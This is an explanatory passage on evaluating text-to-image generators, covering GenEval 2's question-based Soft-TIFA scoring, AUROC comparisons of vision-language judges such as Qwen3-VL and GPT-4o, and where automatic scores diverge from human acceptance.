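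Judges fine-tuned on human preferences may also become less accurate as image generators improve. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, ImageReward was right on 54.0% of the pairs and HPSv2 on 54.7%. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suggest that such models do poorly because several were trained on images from much earlier generators. HPSv2 is also built on CLIP, so weaker vision could partly explain its result.

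### Questions instead of a detector

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model and the old prompts with 800 harder ones. Each prompt has between 3 and 10 *atoms*, which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three red mugs to the left of a green book" has six: the mugs, their number, their colour, the book, its colour, and the position. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per atom and scores the atom by the probability the model gives to the expected answer. Templates generate both the prompts and the questions, so the questions cover every atom.

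The image's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which a single low value pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. If the picture shows four mugs, the judge might give 0.10 to the expected count and 0.95 to each of the other five answers. The ordinary average is 0.81, but the geometric mean is 0.65.

The next table compares the methods using *AUROC*, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5.

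| Model that answers the questions | VQAScore | TIFA | Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.924 | 0.916 | 0.945 |
| GPT-4o | 0.912 | 0.866 | 0.906 |

Qwen3-VL, the newest of the four models, was the best judge with every method, but the choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of model. Qwen2-VL with Soft-TIFA did slightly better than Qwen3-VL with VQAScore. Soft-TIFA also declined less on generators released after the judge. Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions about single atoms are less sensitive to changes in the images, but they warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period.

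A metric can rank images well and still give inaccurate scores. People accepted 31.0% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on the new prompts, but its average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6. For Qwen-Image, the figures were 26.8% and 33.8. Part of the difference comes from the geometric mean, which gives the image with four mugs 0.65 although people would reject it. Soft-TIFA scored Gemini, the best generator, 13.6 points too high, while the old detector scored it 17.7 points too low on the original prompts.

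Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language judge from late 2025, still disagreed with people about actions such as one animal chasing another because it was too strict. Averaged over FLUX.1, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, people accepted 65.0% of the images of such actions, while the judge gave them an average score of 31.4.
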